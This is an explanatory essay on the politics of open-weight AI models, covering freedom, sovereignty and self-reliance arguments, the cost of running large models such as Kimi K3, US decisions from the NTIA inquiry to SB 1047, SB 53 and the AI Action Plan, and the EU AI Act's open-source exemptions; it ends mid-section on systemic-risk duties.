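# Appeals to freedom, sovereignty and self-reliance in the politics of open model weights

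## What open-weight models are and how freedom, sovereignty and self-reliance became arguments for them

An AI model's weights are the numbers that make up the model once its developer has trained it. Anyone who has those numbers and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model, while others post them online for anyone to download. Governments in Washington, Brussels and Beijing are now deciding whether to limit such publication. In much of the debate, supporters of open release appeal to freedom, national sovereignty and independence from suppliers, and people who want limits talk about enemies and criminals. Advocates and officials argued in similar terms in earlier disputes over encryption, files for 3D-printed guns and genetically modified crops, which are old enough that the resulting rules are known.

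### Weights, copies and hosts

Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a host. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) explains that Claude, GPT and Gemini work this way, with the customer sending data to the provider's servers and getting an answer back. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A licence may still set conditions. Moonshot AI, the Chinese laboratory behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Meta restricts some commercial uses of its Llama models.

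Downloading a model means copying a very large file, often from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models. The user can then run the model unchanged or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. A logistics firm can use it to teach a model to handle the firm's paperwork, and someone else can use it to stop a model from refusing requests. People without suitable hardware can pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines.

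Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can quickly alter or withdraw it, because every working copy sits on servers under its control. Once the weights are public, copies sit on machines the developer doesn't know about, and they keep working without any connection to it, even if the original download page is deleted. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this as the central problem for regulators, since users can also remove the built-in safeguards. Supporters of open release concede the point. The July 2026 industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. The two sides disagree about how much this matters, and the permanence that worries regulators attracts users who fear losing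 access to a model.

### Five framings

Framing an issue means presenting it so that one consideration, such as freedom or security, seems to be what the issue is about. Five framings recur in the dispute over open model weights.

The liberty framing is the claim that a restriction violates individuals' freedom to speak, publish, compute or keep secrets. The American Civil Liberties Union's Oklahoma affiliate has a page with the heading "Open models are good for freedom". *America Should Out-Open China*, from the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, places open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency in one fight over whether a lawful technology may exist without a chokepoint that the government can reach. It openly acknowledges that these technologies "WILL empower criminals as well as dissidents".

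That article's title is an example of the identity framing, which ties a position to membership of a group, such as Americans, Europeans, gun owners or open-source developers. A reader who sees the contest as America against China has a reason to favour openness before reading any argument about it.

The sovereignty argument is that a state, or by extension an institution, must control the technology it depends on. Hrant Kostanyan, who works at the model developer Reflection, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) that investment in domestic open-weight models is becoming "a question of economic sovereignty".

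The self-reliance argument sounds similar to the sovereignty argument but concerns users, whether people or organisations. It holds that they should be able to run a technology without a supplier who can watch them or cut them off. Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as "a path to long-term independence". The two arguments can conflict, because a government with full sovereignty over its AI systems may use them to watch its own citizens.

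The security framing is the claim that a technology must be restricted because enemies or criminals will use it. In 2024 the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that "countries of concern" could build open models "into their military and intelligence planning". Supporters of openness also use security arguments, but to oppose restriction. Their main argument is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

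### Gladstein's dissident

The fullest recent statement of the liberty argument is Alex Gladstein's November 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. He opens with an imagined dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs AI to help her plan a protest overnight. If she types her plan into ChatGPT or Claude, it passes through a company's servers and may reach the authorities, but if she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, the plan stays there.

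The argument rests on the ways closed services can leak users' queries. Gladstein writes that the company can read them, a government can demand them, and a rogue employee or a spy can steal them. Companies that want to stay in business in a country will comply with some official requests, as their own transparency reports show. The danger therefore exists even when a company acts in good faith, because someone other than the user holds the record. Ferrari gives an example from a democracy, where a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it.

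Gladstein's second argument is that closed services generally require a credit card from a bank they trust, which shuts out billions of people, many of them under authoritarian rule. By contrast, Gladstein argues, nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from Hugging Face. But ChatGPT has a free tier, so the payment barrier mainly affects heavier use, including the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that Gladstein wants activists to have. A state that filters the internet can also block Hugging Face, although people can still use drives to share copies already in the country.

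Gladstein cites two years of work with dozens of rights advocates, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia, Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Activists have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These examples are good evidence that AI agents help activists but weaker evidence for open weights, since an activist could build a museum for political prisoners with a closed model and would face danger only if the work had to stay secret.

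Gladstein also asks why the top American AI companies oppose open weights, which is too sweeping: OpenAI and Google both signed the July letter.

Gladstein calls local AI, meaning a model that runs on the user's own device, the "holy grail", but acknowledges that it is still at an early stage. Anyone can run a small model on a phone, but phone-sized models "aren't powerful enough to run the personal agents that activists need". The Human Rights Foundation's newsletter likewise says that local models offer the most privacy but are "smaller and less capable". It also describes a halfway option, the secure enclave, which is a sealed-off area of a remote server's hardware that hides the user's data from the model provider. Secure-enclave services have worked only with open models, which supports Gladstein's case for open weights, but dissidents who use them still depend on someone else's server.

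### What self-reliance costs

How far the self-reliance claim holds depends on the size of the model, and a little arithmetic settles most of it. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* documentation. Developers can store each parameter at different precisions, and four bits is a common compact choice. The sum is then:

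2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual file is somewhat larger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded it as 1.56 terabytes on the day of release. Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, which a deployment guide from the chipmaker NVIDIA lists as 16 bits. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", blocks of parameters of which only 16 work on any one token (a fragment of a word). This cuts the computation to about 104 billion parameters per token, but the choice of experts changes from token to token, so a machine must hold all of them in memory to answer quickly.

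The best-equipped MacBook Pro has 128 gigabytes of memory. It would take thirteen of them to hold the file, with almost no memory left to run the model. The practical minimum is a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips or the AMD equivalent, and even there the model "can barely fit", according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide to running it on vLLM's software. Eight chips of the previous type, the B200, fall about 25 gigabytes short. Spheron (2026), which rents out such machines, charged at least $53.92 an hour for the eight-chip B300 server in November 2026. At that rate, running one continuously for a year would cost about $470,000.

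A ministry, a bank or a large university can pay that, but dissidents and most small firms cannot. They must turn to a host, where sharing a server greatly lowers the price. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) puts the cost of serving the model to many users at once at about $0.10 per million tokens, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. If one person rented the whole server and drew the same 50 tokens a second, they would get 180,000 tokens an hour, at about $300 per million. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the shared figure also counts the text that users send in, but the gap would remain after any plausible correction.

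Someone who uses a hosted open-weight model keeps much of the protection against being cut off. Many companies can host the same weights, so a customer can switch to another if one drops them or if their government pressures it. The protection against being watched mostly disappears, since an ordinary host can read the queries just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. The payment barrier also returns. For the largest models, then, open weights give individuals a choice of suppliers and give institutions with their own servers something close to independence.

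Models small enough to run on a laptop are improving quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro. Its score on a composite index of ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, though the laptop's memory limit stayed the same. The top model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only because a volunteer compressed most of its weights to about two bits each. Qwen3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 46 and takes up just 15 gigabytes, so it can run on far cheaper machines. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for running agents locally. Android Authority reported that compressing it to four bits per weight would shrink it from over 55 gigabytes to under 20.

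The last column of the table below gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step command-line work. The scores for the two smaller models come from Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and the Kimi K3 score comes from Moonshot's documentation.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Smallest practical machine | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | Eight-chip B300 server | 88.3 |
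| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Under 20 GB | Well-equipped personal computer | 51.7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 15 GB | Well-equipped personal computer | 60.7 |
| Phone models such as Gemini Nano | Up to about 4 billion | About 2 GB at 4 bits | Phone | No score |

The developers ran the test with different supporting software, so the gaps are approximate, but they are too wide for the software to explain. Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model when Kimi K3 came out, scored 88.0. A dissident with a good laptop can therefore draft, translate and plan in private today, and can run agents of moderate skill, but she can't run the long unsupervised jobs that the largest models handle. Gladstein's admission about phones still holds, but the laptop scene is more realistic than that admission suggests. Much of what she lacks may arrive soon. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that measures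 AI progress, found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that small models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests.

### From free software to "sovereign AI"

The vocabulary of freedom in software is older than open-weight models. In 1983 the American programmer Richard Stallman announced a project to write an operating system that anyone could use and change, and two years later he founded the Free Software Foundation. "Free" referred to liberty, not price. Stallman argued that users should be able to run, study, modify and share a program, and that a company that withheld the source code was exercising power over them. In 1998 a group of developers who wanted businesses to take part adopted the milder term "open source" and stressed reliability and cost.

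The July 2026 letter combines these stages. It credits "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s with challenging corporate control of code, and says their work let American engineers and entrepreneurs build "institutional sovereignty". Stallman wanted individual users to be able to study, modify and run software themselves. The letter applies the same ideas to organisations that want to avoid dependence on one vendor, and by the end to the country as a whole, in the phrase "American sovereignty and prosperity".

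The analogy with software is also imperfect. Open source code tends to become safer as more people inspect it, but users can easily remove an open-weight model's safety training. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, therefore avoids the term "open-source" for such models.

Governments have taken up the phrase "sovereign AI" for national efforts to build or control AI systems. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the idea as a once-niche concern that has become a widely shared priority. An index described in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. In practice, these projects often adapt somebody else's weights. Fifty of them are language models, and of the 40 whose builders disclose their method, 23 start wholly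 or partly from an existing open-weight model.

It is doubtful that this amounts to sovereignty. Sharma grants that a downloaded model gives its holder real control, since the vendor cannot recall it or switch it off, but argues that the holder still depends on others for chips, cloud services, trained engineers and, above all, the next version of the model. The "sovereign AI" system that Malaysia announced in 2025 was a Chinese model, DeepSeek, running on Chinese chips from Huawei, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations warn Europeans that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

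### Framing and cause

Quotations can show that advocates use these framings, but not that the framings change what governments do. Testing for that effect requires the same five facts about each dispute: who used which framing, what the parties stood to gain or lose, what rule was first proposed, what compromise was offered (such as a capability threshold, an exemption or a national opt-out), and what rule resulted.

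Knowing who gains and loses from open weights helps avoid overestimating the influence of these arguments. NVIDIA sells the chips on which people run open models, and Sharma attributes its "sovereign AI" deals with governments to that commercial interest. Kostanyan's employer develops open-weight models. Neither interest makes the arguments wrong. But if a legislature hears a great deal about sovereignty and then declines to restrict open weights, lobbying by the same companies could have produced both the talk and the decision. The legislature might have made the same decision if the companies had talked only about jobs.

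The order of events can also mislead. Officials may choose a policy for trade or military advantage and later defend it in the language of freedom, and advocates choose their words with officials' existing beliefs in mind. A government's first draft is therefore useful evidence. If it already contained the exemption that campaigners later celebrated, their campaign did not create it.

Sometimes technology or law limits what governments can do, regardless of the political arguments. No regulator can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Sharma doubts that an American ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. Under those conditions, one would expect an absence of bans even if nobody had appealed to liberty.

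Better evidence would come from pairs of disputes with similar stakes but different framing and different rules, or from officials who changed position after a new framing appeared while the interests around them stayed the same. Experiments in which a change of wording shifts people's opinions are weaker evidence, since a statute has to get past committees, courts and lobbyists. Knowing that a government cares about sovereignty does not show which policy it will choose, since Malaysian officials used the sovereignty framing in favour of a Chinese model and European researchers use it to urge caution about such models.

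## The first American decisions on open weights, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, American officials considered open weights in a federal inquiry, a California bill, an export rule and a presidential plan. None of these led to a ban on publishing weights. In 2024 officials mostly defended openness as good for research and competition, and by mid-2025 the White House was defending it as a means of national leadership.

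### The campaign for openness

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4.6 directed the Commerce Secretary to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and then report to the president. The order defined dual-use foundation models as those trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It did not restrict their release.

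On 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and argued that openness lets independent researchers check models and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

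In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that there should be no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. His firm led an investment in the French open-weight developer Mistral soon afterwards. The essay also named Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk, so the national argument was circulating well before the government took it up.

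Meta made the fullest corporate case for open models in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg appealed to self-reliance, recalling how Apple's control of its platforms had constrained Meta's products and presenting open models as a way for other companies to avoid the same position. He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them, and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. He was open about Meta's commercial reason for holding this view, which was that selling access to models was not its business.

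### The NTIA's advice to monitor

The NTIA ran the inquiry. It asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren 2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sets out the main arguments. Supporters of limits feared that malicious users would modify open models to find software vulnerabilities or to coach others in making chemical and biological weapons, and that rival states would use American weights to catch up. Some proposed export controls, licences or legal liability for developers. Opponents answered that open distribution speeds up research, lets outsiders find and repair flaws, and spreads political and economic power. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised a letter from civil society groups and academics that made the case for openness to the Commerce Department.

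The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reports that commenters generally accepted marginal risk as the standard. For an open model that explains how to culture a dangerous bacterium, the NTIA would ask whether the danger is greater than that posed by a closed model, by a search engine or small model, and by the open models already in circulation. The danger counts as marginal only if it is greater in all three comparisons. The agency found that no existing model, open or closed, gave users more help with weapons of mass destruction than they could get from the internet.

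The test stops regulators from treating open models more harshly than equally dangerous alternatives, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want limits. Under the third comparison, each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases could greatly increase the danger without any one of them failing the test. The NTIA acknowledged a related problem, that the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after a model with the dangerous capability had been irreversibly released.

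In its report of 30 July 2024, the NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, including through compulsory audits and disclosures if appropriate, and to track how long open models take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones. It also said the government should be ready to act if the risks grew, possibly by limiting access to weights. The delay matters because it gives regulators time to prepare for capabilities that closed models have today and open models will probably have within months or years.

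Both supporters and opponents of limits on open weights could cite the report. The headline of the agency's fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) said the report called for "Monitoring, But Not Mandating Restrictions", and the fact sheet stressed the gains for small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. Supporters of limits could point to the report's advice to keep restrictions available. Geopolitics was only one of the report's five subjects, along with public safety, social effects, competition and research, and uncertainty about the future. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024), a civil society group's statement welcoming the report, listed American geopolitical interests among the things open models could serve.

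### SB 1047 and the problem of other people's copies

While the NTIA worked on its report, California legislators were drafting binding requirements. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if that computing cost more than $100 million. The compute threshold was about ten times what had been used to train any model existing in June 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest American open-weight model when Meta released it that July, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would not have covered it.

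Developers above the threshold would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, secure the model against intruders, and build the ability to shut it down. Before release they would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, they could not have released the model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

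Two of these duties fitted open weights badly, because developers cannot control copies on other people's computers. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill would make developers liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control", and argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), includes this objection and describes the shutdown duty as a source of "constant consternation for the open-source community".

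Legislators responded by rewriting both duties. The table follows them through three versions.

| Provision | Bill as it reached the Assembly committee, June 2024 | Committee's proposed text, June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must be able to shut down | Copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, except models obtained under a standard, non-negotiated licence | Training, the model itself, and derivatives the developer controls | Training, and only those models and derivatives the developer controls |
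| When someone who fine-tunes the model becomes its responsible developer | After using more than 25 percent of the original computing power | After using 3 × 10^25 operations | After using 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |

In June, the committee told open-source developers they could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch. The committee's own wording still listed "a covered model" without specifying whose model, but the final text closed that gap and gave open developers what they needed on shutdown.

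They did not get the same relief on modified models. The committee noted that OpenAI had told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore alter a model's behaviour with very little training, while the original developer stayed responsible until that person had used nearly a third of the threshold computing power. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of modifications.

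The final text softened this but did not remove it. A developer still had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a catastrophe. The clause on fine-tuned copies was also clumsily drafted. Read literally, it covered only copies that someone had spent more than $10 million on, which would leave out nearly all of the cheap modifications that worried people. Developers of open weights also had to get everything right before release, because they could not correct mistakes afterward as developers of closed models could.

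### Who fought over the bill

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and argued for it on security grounds. The Action Fund wrote that without rules, citizens' safety "could be imperiled" and the nation's security seriously harmed. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener argued for acting before disaster struck, saying, "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen".

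In June the committee listed nineteen registered opponents, mainly business associations, including the state Chamber of Commerce, the technology group TechNet, land title insurers and a trade association for road barricades. The Chamber of Commerce warned of vague requirements, harsh penalties and harm to startups, and argued that the bill should regulate high-risk uses rather than the technology itself. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, wanted "an abundance of frontier models - open and closed alike". No open-source project was on the list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a prominent American digital liberties group, had registered its support on the condition that legislators amend the bill. The record at this stage contained almost no appeals to liberty in the strict sense of a right to publish.

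Opposition to the bill on open-science grounds grew over the summer. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August that it would shackle open-source development and cripple academic research. She objected to the kill switch requirement, although by then it covered only models under the developer's control. Li was starting a company, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill. Meta argued that the bill would endanger the open models that small businesses relied on. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Both chambers of the state legislature nonetheless passed the final version at the end of August.

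### The veto and its reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) first objected that a rule covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since small specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and worried about curtailing innovation.

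The message contains nothing about open source, open weights or academic research. It closely matches the business associations on two points. Its complaint about high-risk settings is the same as the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about regulating technology instead of uses, and the CalChamber (2024) statement thanking the governor repeated its warning about innovation. But its objection to the threshold, that small models may be equally dangerous, would justify regulating more models, including many open ones, and no opponent of the bill had been asking for that.

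Newsom had given a different account twelve days earlier, at a conference in San Francisco, speaking of the bill's possible "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Newsom therefore knew of the concern about open source but left it out of the formal reasons. It may have influenced the decision, or Newsom may have been using a sympathetic group to explain a choice that larger companies also wanted. The speech and the message don't show which. The effect of open-source complaints on the bill's text is easier to trace, because legislators narrowed the shutdown duty after those complaints and described the change as a response to them.

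### What SB 53 asks of open developers

The veto's stated reasons look weaker in light of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. He had objected that a threshold based on model size could give a false sense of security, but SB 53 again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which he accepted once the duties attached to it were lighter. The act drops the cost test and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

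Under SB 53, a developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

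Open developers get no exemption. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify and copy, so publishing weights triggers the same paperwork as opening a paid service. But the law does not impose a shutdown duty, prohibit the release of risky models, or make developers responsible for what others later do to their weights. Its cybersecurity provision concerns unreleased weights. A company can therefore comply fully and still publish all its weights. Li co-led the expert group that Newsom appointed on the day of the veto. The group's June 2025 report, which stressed transparency, prepared the way for this approach.

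### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on model weights for the first time. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, limited exports of advanced chips and required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The licence requirement for weights started at 10^26 training operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The Bureau reasoned that thieves who obtain a set of weights can copy it and send it anywhere at once.

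The Bureau required no licence for open-weight models, although the same fact about copying might have led officials to control publication, which sends weights to every country at once. It described this as its general practice and cited the NTIA's report in support. American export rules already did not control most published information, a principle central to the 1990s fight over encryption source code.

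A second provision exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The exemption applied even to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reasoning was that restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Each stronger open release, whether American or Chinese, would have freed more closed models from licensing.

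The rule already exempted open weights when it was published, so the protests that followed cannot have produced the exemption. The campaign of 2023 and 2024 may have helped indirectly, through the NTIA report. But the Bureau's own justifications were about security and American leadership in technology, and did not include a liberty argument for publishing weights. Officials would also have had trouble controlling downloads, which gave them a practical reason not to restrict open weights.

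The weights controls never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) reported. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with countries it placed in a second tier. NVIDIA and other critics had focused on the chip limits. The withdrawal changed nothing for open weights, which the rule had not restricted.

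### DeepSeek and the argument from leadership

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, under a licence that allowed almost any use. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, the leading closed model of that type, on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips. A week later NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry.

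Until then, national security had been an argument both for and against open weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model, as supporters of restriction had warned could happen. Days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Dahlgren had already argued for openness by appealing to the Pentagon's own concerns. If a contractor builds a military system on an open model, other firms can compete to maintain it, whereas a closed model ties the buyer to one vendor. This applies the self-reliance argument to a government department. The Army had recently turned down a bid for a new aircraft that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bid did not fully meet its requirements for sharing technical data. Dahlgren also asked whether Chinese open models would fill the gap if American ones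 were no longer available.

After R1, a ban on American releases could no longer keep strong open models out of circulation, and it would have left a Chinese company to supply them. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On Meta's earnings call that month, Zuckerberg said that one open standard would emerge globally and that it should be American for the sake of national advantage. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI, which had released no large language model with open weights since 2019, had been "on the wrong side of history" on open weights.

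R1 also strengthened the opposite view. Within days, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off trade in AI technology with China. Critics thought it was so broad that it could punish people for downloading DeepSeek, but the bill did not advance.

DeepSeek's effect on the government's position is hard to measure because R1 appeared on the day Trump took office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order that same day, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer, ending the mandate behind the NTIA inquiry. The administration would probably have favoured open models anyway. DeepSeek more plausibly made the argument for them urgent and supplied a named competitor.

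### "Founded on American values"

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". It repeats the older arguments that open models let startups avoid depending on a closed provider and let businesses and governments keep sensitive data in-house, and that academics need weights for rigorous experiments. It also makes a new argument, that open models have "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards in business and research (quoted in FedScoop 2025). The plan concludes that the United States needs "leading open models founded on American values".

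*Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), an analysis from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, presents the plan as an attempt to reverse a shift toward DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. These models attracted countries that worried about their sovereignty and preferred a model they could control to a contract with an American company. The plan offered them American open models. Washington's interests and theirs only partly coincide. A foreign ministry that downloads an American model gets the independence it wanted, and Washington gets influence over the standard, but the weights work just as well if relations sour.

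The plan left vague what "American values" required of an open model. Its preceding section, on protecting free speech and American values, dealt with the content of models' output. It called for the government to buy only from developers whose models were free of "top-down ideological bias", and for the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Neither step concerned the freedom to publish weights. People who appealed to freedom in that sense were having more success at the state level, and Montana had passed a "right to compute" law in April.

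The practical measures were modest. They included better access to computing power for startups and academics, and meetings led by the NTIA to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. Whether to release weights remained "fundamentally up to the developer", as it had been in July 2024, when the NTIA justified that position mainly on grounds of research, competition and uncertain evidence. The federal government reached the same result under both framings, so the change of language cannot explain it. The new language may have made a later reversal harder, though, by making open release a stated aim rather than something the government tolerated.

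Companies still decided for themselves whether to release their weights. A week after the plan came out, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source as its systems grew more powerful. On 5 August OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which Altman promoted as part of an American AI stack built on democratic values. The leadership argument was also narrower than the case Mozilla's signatories had made in 2023, which defended openness regardless of who the developer was. A policy of promoting American open models does not protect Chinese ones, and by 2026 some officials in the same administration wanted to restrict those.

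## The European Union's exemptions for open models

The European Union was writing rules for open weights into law while American officials were deciding against limits on them. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts developers of open models from some of its paperwork, but the exemption does not cover sufficiently powerful models. The governments and companies that fought over these rules in 2023 argued mainly about whether Europe could regulate its own young AI firms without putting itself at a disadvantage. By 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had turned a version of that argument into an official programme of "technological sovereignty".

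### The duties that open models escape

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. The developer's basic duties are to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

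The first two duties do not apply to a model under a "free and open-source licence" whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, according to the European Commission's official online text of *Article 53*. Developers of such models outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. Legislators justified these exemptions in the Act's preamble by saying that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights and architecture already discloses much of what the paperwork would contain. The two copyright-related duties still apply because published weights reveal little about the training data.

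| Duty | Closed model | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
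| Safety testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

A separate exemption covers AI systems rather than the models inside them. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that systems under open licences fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency rules, such as those for chatbots. Someone who publishes a free tool for sorting photographs therefore has no obligations under the Act, but a free tool for screening job applicants must meet the same standards as a commercial one.

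### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that it does not pose such a risk. Otherwise the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against deliberate attempts to misuse it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders.

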